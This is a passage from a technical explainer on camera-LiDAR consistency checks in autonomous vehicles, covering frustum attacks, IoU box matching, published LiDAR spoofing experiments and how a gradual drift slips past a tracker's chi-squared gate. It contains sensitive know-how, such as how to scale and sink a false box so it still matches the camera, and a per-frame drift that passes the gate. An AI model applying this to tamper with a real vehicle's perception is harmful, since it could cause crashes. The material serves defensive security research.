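# Checking camera and LiDAR against each other to detect attacks that change what a vehicle perceives

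## What do a camera and a LiDAR each report, and what does an attack on scene semantics change?

An autonomous vehicle perceives the road through several kinds of sensor, most often cameras and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The two rely on different physics, so a vehicle can compare their readings of the same street, and a disagreement may be a sign that someone has tampered with one of them. Security researchers study such comparisons as a defence against attacks that add, remove or move objects in the vehicle's picture of its surroundings. How much a comparison can detect depends on what both sensors measure, and this overlap is smaller than one might expect.

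### What each sensor measures

A camera records the direction from which light arrives, along with its colour and brightness. Engineers usually reason about it with the pinhole model, in which every ray of light passes through a single point on its way to the image. Take a point in the world with coordinates (X, Y, Z), where Z is the distance straight ahead of the camera and f is the camera's focal length. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) derive in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, that point lands in the image at

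x = fX/Z, y = fY/Z.

A camera image preserves only the ratios between X, Y and Z. Doubling all three leaves the point on the same pixel, so a single image does not determine its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away appears 90 pixels wide, as does an object 3.6 metres wide at 40 metres.

Perception software marks each object in an image with a rectangle called a 2D box. Lines extended outward from the camera through the box's four corners enclose a pyramid of space called the frustum. An object at any distance along the frustum can fill the same box if it is the right size. The camera doesn't measure this distance, but software can estimate it from context, such as the usual size of a car or where its wheels meet the road. This is called monocular 3D detection.

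A LiDAR measures distance by sending out pulses of light, mostly infrared, and timing their echoes. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the pulse's round-trip time. An echo from a car 30 metres away arrives after about 200 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the point by 15 centimetres. The distance and the pulse's direction together give a position in three dimensions, and a full sweep produces a set of these positions, called a point cloud. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the two sensors as complementary because the camera gives dense two-dimensional detail over a limited field of view, while the LiDAR gives sparse points over as much as 360 degrees.

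The two sensors also mostly fail in different conditions. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor fusion, reports that cameras read signs and lane markings well but degrade in darkness and glare. LiDAR works regardless of ambient light, but heavy rain or fog can spoil its returns, and the review rates both sensors poor in fog. The two sensors can therefore disagree about a scene that nobody has tampered with, and a defender has to allow for this.

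### From raw data to the brakes

In the vehicle whose perception is under discussion, called the ego vehicle, a detector, now a neural network, turns sensor data into detections. A camera detection is a box in the image, with a position, height and width, plus a class such as "car". A LiDAR detection is a box in space, with three coordinates, three dimensions and a heading. Fusion combines the two sensors' information. A tracker then links detections over time into tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position and motion. The software uses the tracks to predict what other road users will do, then plans a path and sends commands to the steering and brakes.

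Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) stress in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey format in security research). A false object can therefore pass through many later stages. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, followed errors from the sensor through to the vehicle's motion and found that brief ones often disappear before they affect that motion. Trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection, and a false object generally has to persist over several frames before the vehicle brakes for it. Later stages can also make an error worse. A tracker fills the gaps in an intermittent false object, and prediction can extend the path of a false car at middle distance until it appears to cross the ego vehicle's lane.

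Fusion can happen at three places in this chain. The earliest is in the raw data or features, the internal numerical descriptions that a network computes before it identifies any object. Software might project LiDAR points onto the image and feed both into one network, or it might run a separate encoder for each sensor and merge their outputs. Wei and colleagues call merging features the most widely used approach, and *TriLICT* (2026), a paper on labelling road scenes from camera and LiDAR together, also describes it as dominant.

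Software can also combine the sensors' results after each sensor has its own list of detections, which is called late fusion. It can pair the boxes of one sensor with those of the other to get the best total match, a step called assignment, or it can leave the merging to the tracker, which updates each track with detections from whichever sensor supplies them. Hallyburton and colleagues place Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the tracker group. According to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), engineers often choose late fusion for safety-critical functions such as collision avoidance because it tolerates the partial failure of a sensor.

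Checking the camera and LiDAR against each other to detect an attack requires a separate report from each. A network that merges their features produces only one list of objects, so a vehicle with such a network would need at least one more detector, running on a single sensor, to have something to compare that list with.

### Adding, hiding and moving objects

Scene semantics means what is in a scene, where it is and how the objects relate to one another, as distinct from raw pixels and points. Hallyburton and colleagues sort attacks on scene semantics by their outcome. A false positive is an object that the vehicle perceives but that does not exist on the road, and the vehicle may brake hard or swerve to avoid it. In a false negative, the vehicle fails to perceive a real object, and the planner may steer straight into it.

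The remaining outcome is translation, where a real object appears in the wrong place. This amounts to a false negative at the true position and a false positive at the new one. The ego vehicle may drive into the car ahead if that car appears farther away than it is, or make an emergency stop if it appears closer. Hallyburton and colleagues named translation separately partly because some fusion software requires exactly one 3D box for every 2D box, so a false object can appear only by replacing a real one.

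All this differs from the better-known way of attacking neural networks, which is to add faint noise to an image. There the attacker adds a change δ to the input and keeps its size within a limit:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The subscript p specifies how size is measured. In the most common version, the limit applies to each pixel separately, and ε is so small that a person sees no difference. The picture still shows the same scene, but the network's output is wrong.

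A translation attack, by contrast, changes the data a great deal, and the network interprets the changed data correctly. If the attack moves a van's LiDAR points to 45 metres, "van at 45 metres" correctly describes those points, even though the real van is somewhere else. Training the network to interpret its input more reliably does not prevent this error.

### Why a moved cluster still counts as a car

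Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, turn this observation into an argument about network design. It rests on a property called translation equivariance. Write P for a set of points, T for the operation that shifts everything by the same displacement t, and f for the network. The network is equivariant if

f(T(P)) = T(f(P)).

Shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. *Tensor field networks* (2018) gets this property by having the network use only the differences between points. Shifting two points rᵢ and rⱼ by t doesn't change their difference, because (rᵢ + t) − (rⱼ + t) = rᵢ − rⱼ. Everything the network computes about a car's shape is therefore the same wherever the car is.

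Designers want a network to recognize a car in the same way whether it is in the left or right lane. Otherwise, the network would have to learn to recognize cars separately at every position on the road. *Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) builds a detector around this property and extends it to rotations and reflections on the road plane.

A certified defence proves that a network's answer cannot change as long as the change to the input stays within a stated bound. Moving a van by 20 metres moves every one of its points by 20 metres, far outside any bound meant for noise, so the proof doesn't apply. Sub-sampling, a related technique, runs the detector on many random subsets of the data and combines the answers, so that a few malicious points are absent from most subsets and have little effect on the result. It fails when the whole van has been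 moved, because every subset then contains a sparser van in the wrong place, and the combined answer is wrong too. Hallyburton and Pajic conclude that no amount of sub-sampling or ensembling (combining several models) can counter such an attack, and that injected points in the pattern of a real object have much the same effect.

They reason here from how the networks work and report no experiment on certified defences. The reasoning may have limits, because equivariance is often only approximate. *Deformable Filter Convolution for Point Cloud Reasoning* (2019) points out that many popular networks sort points into the cells of a fixed grid, and a shift can push a point into a different cell. This is little help to a defender, because a detector that lost track of cars as they crossed from cell to cell would be useless in traffic. A usable detector therefore has to be nearly equivariant in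 practice.

Distance offers a better clue, because the number of laser returns from an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A cluster moved unchanged from 20 metres to 40 therefore has about four times as many points as a real car would have there. Detectors seem insensitive to such discrepancies. Hallyburton and colleagues found that a random scatter of false points passed for a vehicle about as often as points arranged in a vehicle's outline. A separate test could still check for the wrong density, but it would need the distance at which the cluster is supposed to be, which a purely relative description of the points omits.

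The argument rules out, fairly convincingly, any defence that examines only the internal shape of the cluster. Evidence of the move has to come from elsewhere, such as the surroundings, earlier moments, or another sensor. The argument does not rule out certification in general. Zhang and colleagues list work that proves guarantees for fused perception, and such a guarantee can hold against the attacks its proof covers.

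### Who can alter the data, and what researchers have tested

Some attackers reach the data by sending false signals to a sensor, such as light that a LiDAR registers as echoes. Zhang and colleagues note that viewing angle, distance, the number of points an attacker can inject and the protections in newer LiDARs limit such attacks.

Other attacks place objects in the scene, such as printed patches or specially shaped or reflective items. A physical object can affect several sensors at once, but the attacker has to design it in advance, while the ego vehicle's view of it keeps changing.

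An attacker with access to the vehicle's software has the most freedom, because they can alter data after the sensor has recorded it. Hallyburton and Pajic do not specify how the attack is carried out, and assume the attacker can change any part of an existing detection's box. This assumption gives the attacker a lot of power, so it makes a demanding test for a check, but an attack that works under it may not be possible for someone with a laser at the roadside.

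Most published attacks were never tested against a system that compares sensors. Khan and colleagues selected 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 out of 124 candidate papers. Of these, 17 attack cameras, 17 attack LiDAR, 7 attack radar and 7 attack fusion. Two of the seven fusion studies concern the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so at most five concern camera and LiDAR detection. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack in question.

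Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers, including work on drones and ground robots, and found a similar pattern using a different count. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated 4 against a system with sensor fusion. The two surveys draw on overlapping literature, so they do not independently confirm each other. Still, so few attacks have been tested against fusion that a high success rate against a single sensor is little evidence of how an attack would perform against a vehicle with two.

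A consistency check measures the difference D(C, L) between the camera's report C and the LiDAR's report L of the same scene, and raises an alarm when D(C, L) > τ. D may simply be based on the overlap between two boxes, or it may compare whole scene graphs, which record objects and the relations between them. The threshold τ must be high enough to allow for ordinary differences caused by fog, imperfect calibration and objects that only one sensor can detect.

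Any such test assumes that the attacker cannot make all the sensors agree. Hallyburton and Pajic state that comparing sensors adds security if attackers cannot consistently compromise all of them at once. This condition can fail, and Khan's *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates a case where camera and LiDAR data both contain the same false object at the same place.

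## Why does matching objects between camera and LiDAR accept an object that has been moved?

A vehicle usually compares camera and LiDAR detections in the camera's image, which doesn't show distance directly. An attacker who changes only the LiDAR data can therefore make an object appear much closer or farther away while the two sensors still appear to agree. Vehicles with late fusion already run this comparison, so it is an obvious candidate for a security check. A LiDAR detection with no match in the image may be false, and a camera detection with no match in the LiDAR data may be a real object that an attacker has hidden.

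### How the software pairs detections

Hallyburton and Pajic describe the standard procedure in an appendix. It starts with a list of 2D boxes from the camera and a list of 3D boxes from the LiDAR. The software uses the pinhole formulas to project the eight corners of each 3D box into the image, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains all eight points, which gives each LiDAR detection a 2D box like those from the camera.

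The software then measures how well each projected rectangle overlaps each camera box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B).

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0. The score falls quickly as the boxes move apart. Shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width lowers the score to 0.5. The scores go into a matrix with a row for each camera detection and a column for each LiDAR detection.

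Assignment then means choosing pairs from this matrix, with at most one partner for each detection and the highest possible total score. Taking the best single match first doesn't always achieve this. Suppose a car and a van are close together in the image and the scores are:

| | LiDAR box 1 | LiDAR box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera box: car | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Camera box: van | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Pairing the car with box 1 uses the highest score in the matrix, but it leaves the van with box 2, for a total of 0.90. The other pairing totals 1.35. With ten objects per sensor there are more than 3.6 million possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all, and the Jonker-Volgenant algorithm gets the same total, usually faster. Both conventionally minimise a cost, so software gives them a quantity such as 1 − IoU. (The appendix prints a minimisation of IoU itself,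 which taken literally would select the worst matches.)

The solver returns the best pairing it can find, even if it is a bad one. On a road with a single car, it pairs the only LiDAR box with the only camera box, however little they overlap. The last step therefore drops every pair whose IoU is below a threshold. In a sparse scene, only this threshold can reject a moved object. Engineers can't set it very high, because detectors draw boxes loosely, calibration is imperfect, and a moving car shifts a little between the camera's exposure and the LiDAR's sweep.

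Even a very strict threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a LiDAR box twice as large and twice as far away projects to the same rectangle and gets the same score.

### The largest move that passes

An attack that exploits this is called a frustum attack. It puts or moves an object in the LiDAR data inside the frustum of a real object, so that the camera still seems to confirm it. Hallyburton and Pajic ask how far an attacker could take this, and write the answer as an optimisation problem. Let pⱼ be the position of LiDAR detection dⱼ, let dᵢ be its partner in the camera image, and let a bar mark whatever the attacker has altered. The attacker's problem is to

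maximise Σⱼ ‖p̄ⱼ − pⱼ‖

subject to IoU(dᵢ, project(d̄ⱼ)) ≥ ζ and V_min ≤ h̄ⱼ · l̄ⱼ · w̄ⱼ ≤ V_max.

The first line adds up how far the objects have moved. The first constraint keeps each altered box matched to its camera partner with an overlap of at least ζ, and the second keeps the box's volume (height times length times width) plausible. Reported moves exceed 40 metres with the IoU still above 0.9.

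A small example shows where that number comes from. A pinhole camera is 1.65 metres above a flat road, with a car straight ahead at 20 metres. The example considers only the face of the car towards the camera, which is 1.5 metres high and 1.8 metres wide. The focal length is again 1,000 pixels, so the car is 90 pixels wide in the image. Its roof is 7.5 pixels below the horizon and the bottom of its wheels is 82.5 pixels below.

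Now move the car back to 40 metres in the LiDAR data, keeping its size and leaving it on the road. Its projected box shrinks to 45 pixels wide and spans 3.75 to 41.25 pixels below the horizon. The two boxes share about 1,519 square pixels out of a combined 6,919, so the IoU is 0.22 and most thresholds would reject the pair. For a car moved from 20 metres to 20k metres (with k at least 1), the general formula is

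IoU = (1.1 − 0.1k) / (k² + 0.1k − 0.1).

Solving for k gives the farthest position that passes. At a threshold of 0.5, the car can move back to about 27 metres, and at 0.3, to about 35. The formula is symmetric, so at 0.5 the car can also move forward to about 15 metres. At 0.9, it can move back only one metre, to 21 metres.

So a car that keeps its real size and stays on the road can't be moved 40 metres, or close to it, at an IoU of 0.9. It would have to start about 800 metres away, far beyond the range of an automotive LiDAR. The attacker gets the large displacement by also changing the box's size and height. If the box grows in proportion to its distance and sinks along the lines of the frustum, its projection never changes and the IoU stays at 1 at any range. At 40 metres, the car is then 3 metres high and 3.6 metres wide, and its wheels are 1.65 metres below the road. If the attacker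 instead moves it closer, to 10 metres, it is half its real size and floats 0.8 metres above the ground.

The volume constraint does little to prevent this. Hallyburton and Pajic give 150 cubic metres, the volume of a semi-truck, as an example of a plausible bound. If a car is 4.5 metres long and the attacker triples its height and width but not its length, the attacker can move it from 20 metres away to 60 metres away with perfect overlap, and its volume will be only 109 cubic metres.

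Their text does list stricter limits. Each dimension of the box should stay within observed values, a ground vehicle should stay at ground level, and it shouldn't pitch or roll. The printed optimisation leaves out the limit on vertical position, along with those on single dimensions, and includes only the one on volume. The 40-metre figure is therefore best read as how much a bare IoU test allows. A defender could add the missing limits as tests. A ground-contact test asks whether the bottom of the LiDAR box is at the height of the road, and a size-for-class test asks whether a box labelled "car" has the dimensions of a car. For the car in the example, the farthest position that passes is then:

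| Tests in use | IoU at least 0.9 | IoU at least 0.5 | IoU at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU only | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| IoU and ground contact | 22 m | 37 m | 55 m |
| IoU and exact size | 21 m | 28 m | 37 m |
| IoU, ground contact and exact size | 21 m | 27 m | 35 m |

The size check is the main limit on how far an object can be moved, but a real test can't require an exact size because cars vary. If boxes can be a fifth larger, every distance in the "exact size" row also grows by a fifth. A single width limit for all classes is looser still. Ordinary lorries are up to about 2.6 metres wide, so it would have to accept a car that wide, which could be at 29 metres with its IoU still at 1.

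Ground contact is a weaker test for tall vehicles. More than half of a truck 4 metres high is above the camera's horizon, and a tall enough box standing on the road can fill that part of the image from any distance. At a threshold of 0.5, ground contact alone therefore doesn't limit how far such a truck can move. The test also requires the height of the road. In the example, the sunken car at 40 metres would look normal if the road dropped 1.65 metres over those 20 metres, a gradient of about 8%.

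Without the two tests, an attacker could move an object any distance undetected. Together, they limit the move to 7 to 15 metres at the looser thresholds, which is still enough to mislead a vehicle about its gap to the car ahead. Tightening that limit further requires an independent estimate of the object's distance, such as one from monocular 3D detection.

### The experiments behind the frustum attack

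Hallyburton and colleagues introduced the frustum attack at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, three years before the optimisation above. Their attacker is much weaker. He can't tamper with the camera or the vehicle's software, and he knows only roughly where a real car is. He can add at most 200 false points to the LiDAR data, leaving the real car's points where they are.

Hallyburton and colleagues first tried naive spoofing, which places false points without regard to what the camera sees. It worked well at close range against three detectors that used only LiDAR, but mostly failed against detectors that combine camera and LiDAR. Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD, which are all fusion detectors, generally reported the false object in fewer than 5% of attempts. EPNet, another fusion network, was the exception. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its ordinary error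 rate, since nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

Then they put the false points in the frustum of a real car. The main experiment used KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from real drives, and seven detectors, four of which used fusion. For every vehicle a detector found in the unaltered data, they simulated clusters of 2 to 200 points at distances from 10 metres in front of the vehicle to 30 metres behind it. This produced more than 75 million simulated attacks.

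At ranges of 15 to 40 metres, nearly 100% of vehicles were "attackable" for a false positive with every detector, and for most detectors this held out to 60 metres. False negatives were harder to produce, but at 35 metres the attack could make every detector except EPNet miss about half of the real vehicles. The minimum number of points needed averaged below 20 for nearly all the detectors, and using more than 60 had little further effect.

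The study counts a vehicle as "attackable" if at least one of the tested combinations of point count and distance succeeded. An attacker on the road has to commit to one combination, and will do worse than this. For AVOD, success varied a good deal with placement and range. Attacks also fail close to the real car, where the false cluster and the true one merge into a single detection. The near-100% figure therefore shows that almost every car can be attacked in some way, but it is not the probability that a given attempt succeeds.

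In one translation example from the study, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. The researchers added only 20 points, in a random pattern 7 metres behind the car, and Frustum PointNet placed the car at the position of the added points. This network starts with the camera's 2D box, collects the LiDAR points in the frustum behind that box, and looks for exactly one object among them. Any object it finds there therefore counts as matching the camera's detection, without an IoU check.

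This makes the results hard to apply to the matching procedure described earlier. The fusion networks accepted clusters at distances where a car-sized box on the road would have a low IoU. A vehicle that ran separate detectors and required their boxes to overlap closely would probably reject some of those cases. The large experiment did not include such a check, so it is better evidence that fusion networks are vulnerable than of how often box matching fails.

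### Defences against false LiDAR points

The same study ran three defences that other researchers had designed against LiDAR spoofing. All three check the LiDAR data for signs that an object isn't solid.

A laser beam can't pass through a car, so CARLO treats a detected object as false if many LiDAR points lie behind it, where it should block the view. SVF works inside the detector, giving each point a confidence score based on how the scene looks from the front, and the detector learns to use these scores. Shadow-Catcher examines the region behind an object, where a real one casts a "shadow" without LiDAR points, and flags objects whose shadow looks wrong.

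Hallyburton and colleagues ran nearly 25,000 frustum attacks against each defence, placing the false cluster 5 to 16 metres behind a real car. The table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded against CARLO or Shadow-Catcher, and the share of real objects that Shadow-Catcher wrongly discarded.

| Detector | Attacks passing CARLO | Attacks passing Shadow-Catcher | Real objects discarded by Shadow-Catcher |
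|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Frustum PointNet | 99.8% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars (LiDAR only) | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

The share of attacks that passed CARLO was lowest, at 92.3%, with PIXOR, another LiDAR-only detector. SVF requires retraining the detector, so it was tested only with PointPillars, where 90.3% of attacks passed.

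CARLO fails because the false cluster is behind a real car, which blocks the beams that would otherwise pass through the cluster and produce telltale points behind it. SVF also fails because, seen from the front, the false points are in the same direction as the real car.

Shadow-Catcher did worse than its pass rates suggest, because with every detector in the table it discarded a larger share of the real objects than of the false ones. This may be partly because the false points land in the real car's shadow, which should be empty under this method. Hallyburton and colleagues also had to rebuild all three defences because no source code was available, and the quality of their copy may have affected the result. Their Shadow-Catcher also performed worse against naive spoofing than its designers had reported. They attribute this gap to the original evaluation, which tuned the method on its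 test data and used the true positions of objects, information that a vehicle does not have.

LIFE, the fourth defence, does compare the two sensors. It has three parts. The first matches camera and LiDAR detections in the image. The second picks out a small set of feature points from a stereo camera and checks that the LiDAR has a point at each. The third uses learned predictions to judge whether each sensor's data looks reliable. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run LIFE, but they argue that it must fail because it matches objects in the image, where the attack makes the false cluster agree with the real car. The feature-point check covers only the places where the camera found features, and the cluster is in a sparse area where it found none. The reliability check also works on LiDAR data projected into the image. They add that LIFE's designers acknowledged that it can't detect false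 points behind or very near real objects. Duke University's project page, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, also reports that the attack has passed the other three defences, but only that the evidence "suggests" it would pass LIFE.

The argument about image matching is sound within its scope because it follows from the geometry. The argument about feature points holds only if the real car's LiDAR points are still there. If an attacker removed those points and moved the whole car, as in Hallyburton and Pajic's version of the attack, the stereo camera would find features on the real car with no matching LiDAR points. LIFE might detect this mismatch, which would be worth testing.

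### Spoofing the LiDAR of a moving vehicle

The simulations assume that an attacker can place LiDAR points at a chosen distance. Hallyburton and colleagues supported this with a physical test. They aimed a laser past a parked car at a LiDAR and moved a false cluster steadily away from the car and back again. In a second version, the target car moved. The victim's LiDAR and the attacking device stood still in both versions, and the researchers say nobody had yet demonstrated the attack while the distance and angle between the two devices changed. They used only one LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16.

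*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured what an attacker could do to nine LiDARs. Injecting a chosen pattern of points worked on only one of the sensors measured, the VLP-16. Most newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when to send a false echo. The Hesai XT32 instead gives its pulses a signature, called a fingerprint, and accepts only echoes that carry it. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, and the security benefit is a side effect.

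The attack is stronger on the VLP-16 than the 2022 frustum study by Hallyburton and colleagues supposed. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points, while the frustum study had assumed 200. They also found that the study had overestimated the placement error, which would have made its simulated success rates too low. Its results therefore underestimate the attack on an old LiDAR, though they greatly overestimate it on a new one.

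In simulations with a false vehicle up to 14 metres ahead, random timing, one of the newer features, cut the average success of injection from at least 80% to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector. The training data mattered even more. One detector trained on the nuScenes dataset reported the false vehicle every time, with or without random timing, and could do so from as few as 10 points. These tests counted any overlap with the intended position as a success, which is a lenient standard for an attack meant to move a car to a particular distance. Random timing scatters the false points along the direction of each beam, with a typical spread of 1.5 metres on one sensor and more than 100 metres on another, so the attacker loses control of the distance even though the points may stay inside the frustum.

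Fingerprinting limited the injection to about 100 points. But in a simulation that kept 100 random points from a chosen pattern, average success fell by only 3%.

Removing an object is easier because the attacker doesn't need to choose where the points go. A rapid stream of laser pulses replaces the real echoes with random noise. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used this method to make five real cars disappear from a detector's output for more than ten seconds. It also worked on newer sensors with random timing, although fingerprinting blocked most of the attack.

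Two years later, much the same group tested the attack on a moving vehicle in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025). A roadside device tracked and aimed at an approaching car from up to 110 metres away. With the car at 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian from a newer LiDAR's detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is about its braking distance on that road, excluding the driver's reaction time. An adapted version also defeated fingerprinting every time beyond 40 metres, but much less often at closer range. Injection worked only on an older LiDAR with a predictable scan, where the device added about 1,000 points in the shape of a wall.

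They then tried both attacks on a vehicle driving itself with Autoware, an open-source driving system. After the attack removed an inflatable car from its LiDAR data, the vehicle hit that car at up to 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that wasn't there. The speeds were low for safety and because space was limited.

These experiments show that a laser can hit a moving LiDAR, contrary to an old objection, but they don't demonstrate a frustum attack on one. If an attacker hides a pedestrian from the LiDAR, the camera's detection of that pedestrian has no LiDAR match, and the matching procedure is good at detecting this. To evade the procedure, the attacker must inject a false object at a controlled distance in line with a real one, and newer LiDARs make such precise injection hard. Hiding an object also leaves a patch of random points that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues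 think a vehicle could easily recognise. They still doubt that fusion is a sufficient defence, because other researchers have found ways to attack cameras and radar too.

Other methods don't need a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide a target from a LiDAR on a car moving at less than 10 km/h, and succeeded more than 80% of the time within 4 metres. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect LiDAR beams, which can hide a real obstacle or create a phantom one, and showed the effect on Autoware. Roadside injection can also target a vehicle's estimate of its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) corrupted this estimate by moving false walls back and forth, including in real-world tests.

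*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still counts removal among the most effective kinds of LiDAR spoofing, and notes that the resulting points are close to random noise. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) proposes a defense in the sensor itself, using a LiDAR chip that picks new random parameters for every shot so even an attacker who knows the design can't predict which echoes it will accept.

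Defending the receiver better won't help if the sensor already contains the attacker's malware. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that laser spoofing requires precise aim, tight timing and constant contact with the target, which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle. It studies malware hidden in the LiDAR, which an attacker can activate from a distance. An attacker whose malware rewrites points before they leave the sensor doesn't have to aim a laser or time its pulses. This attacker is much closer than one with a roadside laser to the attacker in Hallyburton and Pajic's optimisation, who can change any box at will.

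## Why does a chi-squared innovation test let a false track grow?

A false object generally has to persist for several frames before it affects how the vehicle drives, so the tracker is another place to look for an attack. Trackers commonly compare each new detection with the position they predicted for the object, and discard those that are too far away. This test, called the chi-squared gate, easily stops a tracked object from jumping 15 metres between two frames. But an attacker can move the object the same 15 metres gradually, because every detection that passes the gate shifts the next prediction.

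### Prediction, update and the gate

The usual tracker is a Kalman filter. According to Hallyburton and colleagues, Apollo, Autoware and the driver-assistance software OpenPilot all use variations on it. For each object, the filter stores a state x, such as position and velocity, and a covariance matrix P that describes the uncertainty in that state. The prediction step moves the state forward by one frame using a motion model F. It also adds some uncertainty Q, since the object may brake or turn:

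x⁻ = Fx, P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q.

Then a measurement y arrives, such as the centre of a LiDAR box. The matrix H selects the part of the state that the sensor measures, and R is the covariance of the sensor's noise. The innovation z is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and S is the covariance that z should have:

z = y − Hx⁻, S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R.

The update step corrects the prediction by a share of the innovation:

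x = x⁻ + Kz, with K = P⁻HᵀS⁻¹.

The gain K is large when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise. The filter also corrects velocity, even if the sensor measures only position, because an object farther ahead than predicted is probably moving faster than predicted.

The gate comes before the update. It computes

g = zᵀS⁻¹z,

which for a single measured quantity is (z/σ)², where σ is the innovation's standard deviation. As Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, set out for linear systems with Gaussian noise, the innovations of a settled filter are independent and Gaussian with mean zero when there is no attack. In that case g follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables, with one degree of freedom for each measured quantity. Engineers choose the share of genuine measurements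 they want to accept and look up the threshold τ. For 99%, τ is 6.63 with one measured quantity, 9.21 with two and 11.34 with three.

Hallyburton and colleagues print the condition for their 99% gate as 0.99 = Pr(g > τ), but the inequality is reversed and should be Pr(g ≤ τ) = 0.99. As printed, the condition gives a threshold of about 0.11 for three coordinates, and the tracker would discard 99% of its genuine measurements. The tracks they report would be very unlikely with such a gate, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiment.

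### Fifteen metres at once, or one metre per frame

If the test uses only the distance to a car ahead, and the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the 99% gate accepts any innovation up to about 1.29 metres. An attacker who suddenly moves the car 15 metres in the LiDAR data produces g = (15/0.5)² = 900, so the gate rejects the measurement.

Suppose the attacker moves the car by 1 metre per frame. A Kalman filter's gains usually settle to constant values, so this example uses fixed gains. The filter adds 0.64 of each innovation to its position estimate and 0.30 of it to its velocity estimate, which is in metres per frame. Before the attack, the car stays at a constant distance from the ego vehicle, and the table gives all positions relative to that starting point.

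| Frame | Measured position | Predicted position | Innovation | g | New velocity estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 m | 0.00 m | 1.00 m | 4.00 | 0.30 m per frame |
| 2 | 2 m | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 4.49 | 0.62 m per frame |
| 3 | 3 m | 2.24 m | 0.76 m | 2.33 | 0.85 m per frame |
| 4 | 4 m | 3.57 m | 0.43 m | 0.73 | 0.98 m per frame |
| 5 | 5 m | 4.82 m | 0.18 m | 0.13 | 1.03 m per frame |

All five measurements pass the test. The innovations shrink because the filter's velocity estimate comes to include the drift, and by the fifth frame the filter predicts nearly all of the false motion. At five frames per second, the car is 15 metres out of place after three seconds, though no innovation has exceeded 1.06 metres.

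The example leaves out noise. If the attacker shifted real, noisy measurements by these amounts, each of the first two would have roughly a 30% chance of failing the gate. Halving the drift would reduce that to about 6%. A single failure does little to stop the attack, because the tracker continues from its prediction, and without an update its uncertainty grows, so the gate is wider in the next frame.

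A filter can't reject every such drift, because a real car that starts to pull away produces the same measurements. The gate is meant to catch errors that don't look like motion, such as a sensor glitch or a detection that belongs to another car. It also hinders an attacker who can't control distance well. On some newer LiDARs, random pulse timing scatters false points over many metres, so a false object would probably jump too much between frames for the filter to keep tracking it.

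The same test works on other quantities that should be regular. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the time between a LiDAR's data packets. This check may detect malware that delays or adds packets, but malware that only rewrites the distances inside them can leave the timing unchanged.

### False tracks in recorded and simulated traffic

The 2022 frustum study tested this kind of gradual movement on a tracker that followed position, velocity and acceleration. The tracker received detections five times a second and used the 99% gate. The detector was Frustum PointNet, which finds one object per frustum, and each frustum had its own track. Hallyburton and colleagues did not force the detector to report the false points or the tracker to accept them.

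The first scene is a large intersection with a stationary car 35 metres away. Ten simulated clusters of 65 false points appeared behind that car over two seconds, spaced so that a vehicle seemed to accelerate towards the ego vehicle. The detector reported eight of the ten, and all eight passed the gate. The resulting track, extended forward, predicted a collision in just over one second.

The chi-squared test offers little protection here because the false track has almost no genuine history. After the first few detections, the filter compares the attacker's data with predictions based on the attacker's earlier data, so the injected positions only have to be consistent with one another to pass.

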